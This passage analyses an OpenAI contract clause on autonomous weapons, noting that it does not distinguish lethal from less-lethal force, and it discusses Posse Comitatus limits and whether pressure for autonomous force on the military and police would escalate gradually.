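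OpenAI's clause refers to "autonomous weapons" without the word "lethal", and the Pentagon directive it cites covers both lethal and less-lethal force. The clause would therefore treat a robot with a Taser the same as one with a rifle, leaving the same gap where no rule requires human control. If soldiers used a robot on a crowd in an American city, the contract's restriction on domestic law enforcement could matter more. It bars such use except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other applicable law.

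The Pentagon asked AI developers to allow every lawful use at once. Critics expect a more gradual path, in which mild weapons first make software control acceptable and deadlier uses follow. Neither side's published argument depended on how much a weapon would hurt. This is evidence that pressure for autonomous force can arise without a less-lethal stage, at least in a military. It is weaker evidence about police departments, which have no supply-chain law to use against a developer that refuses to help them arm a drone.
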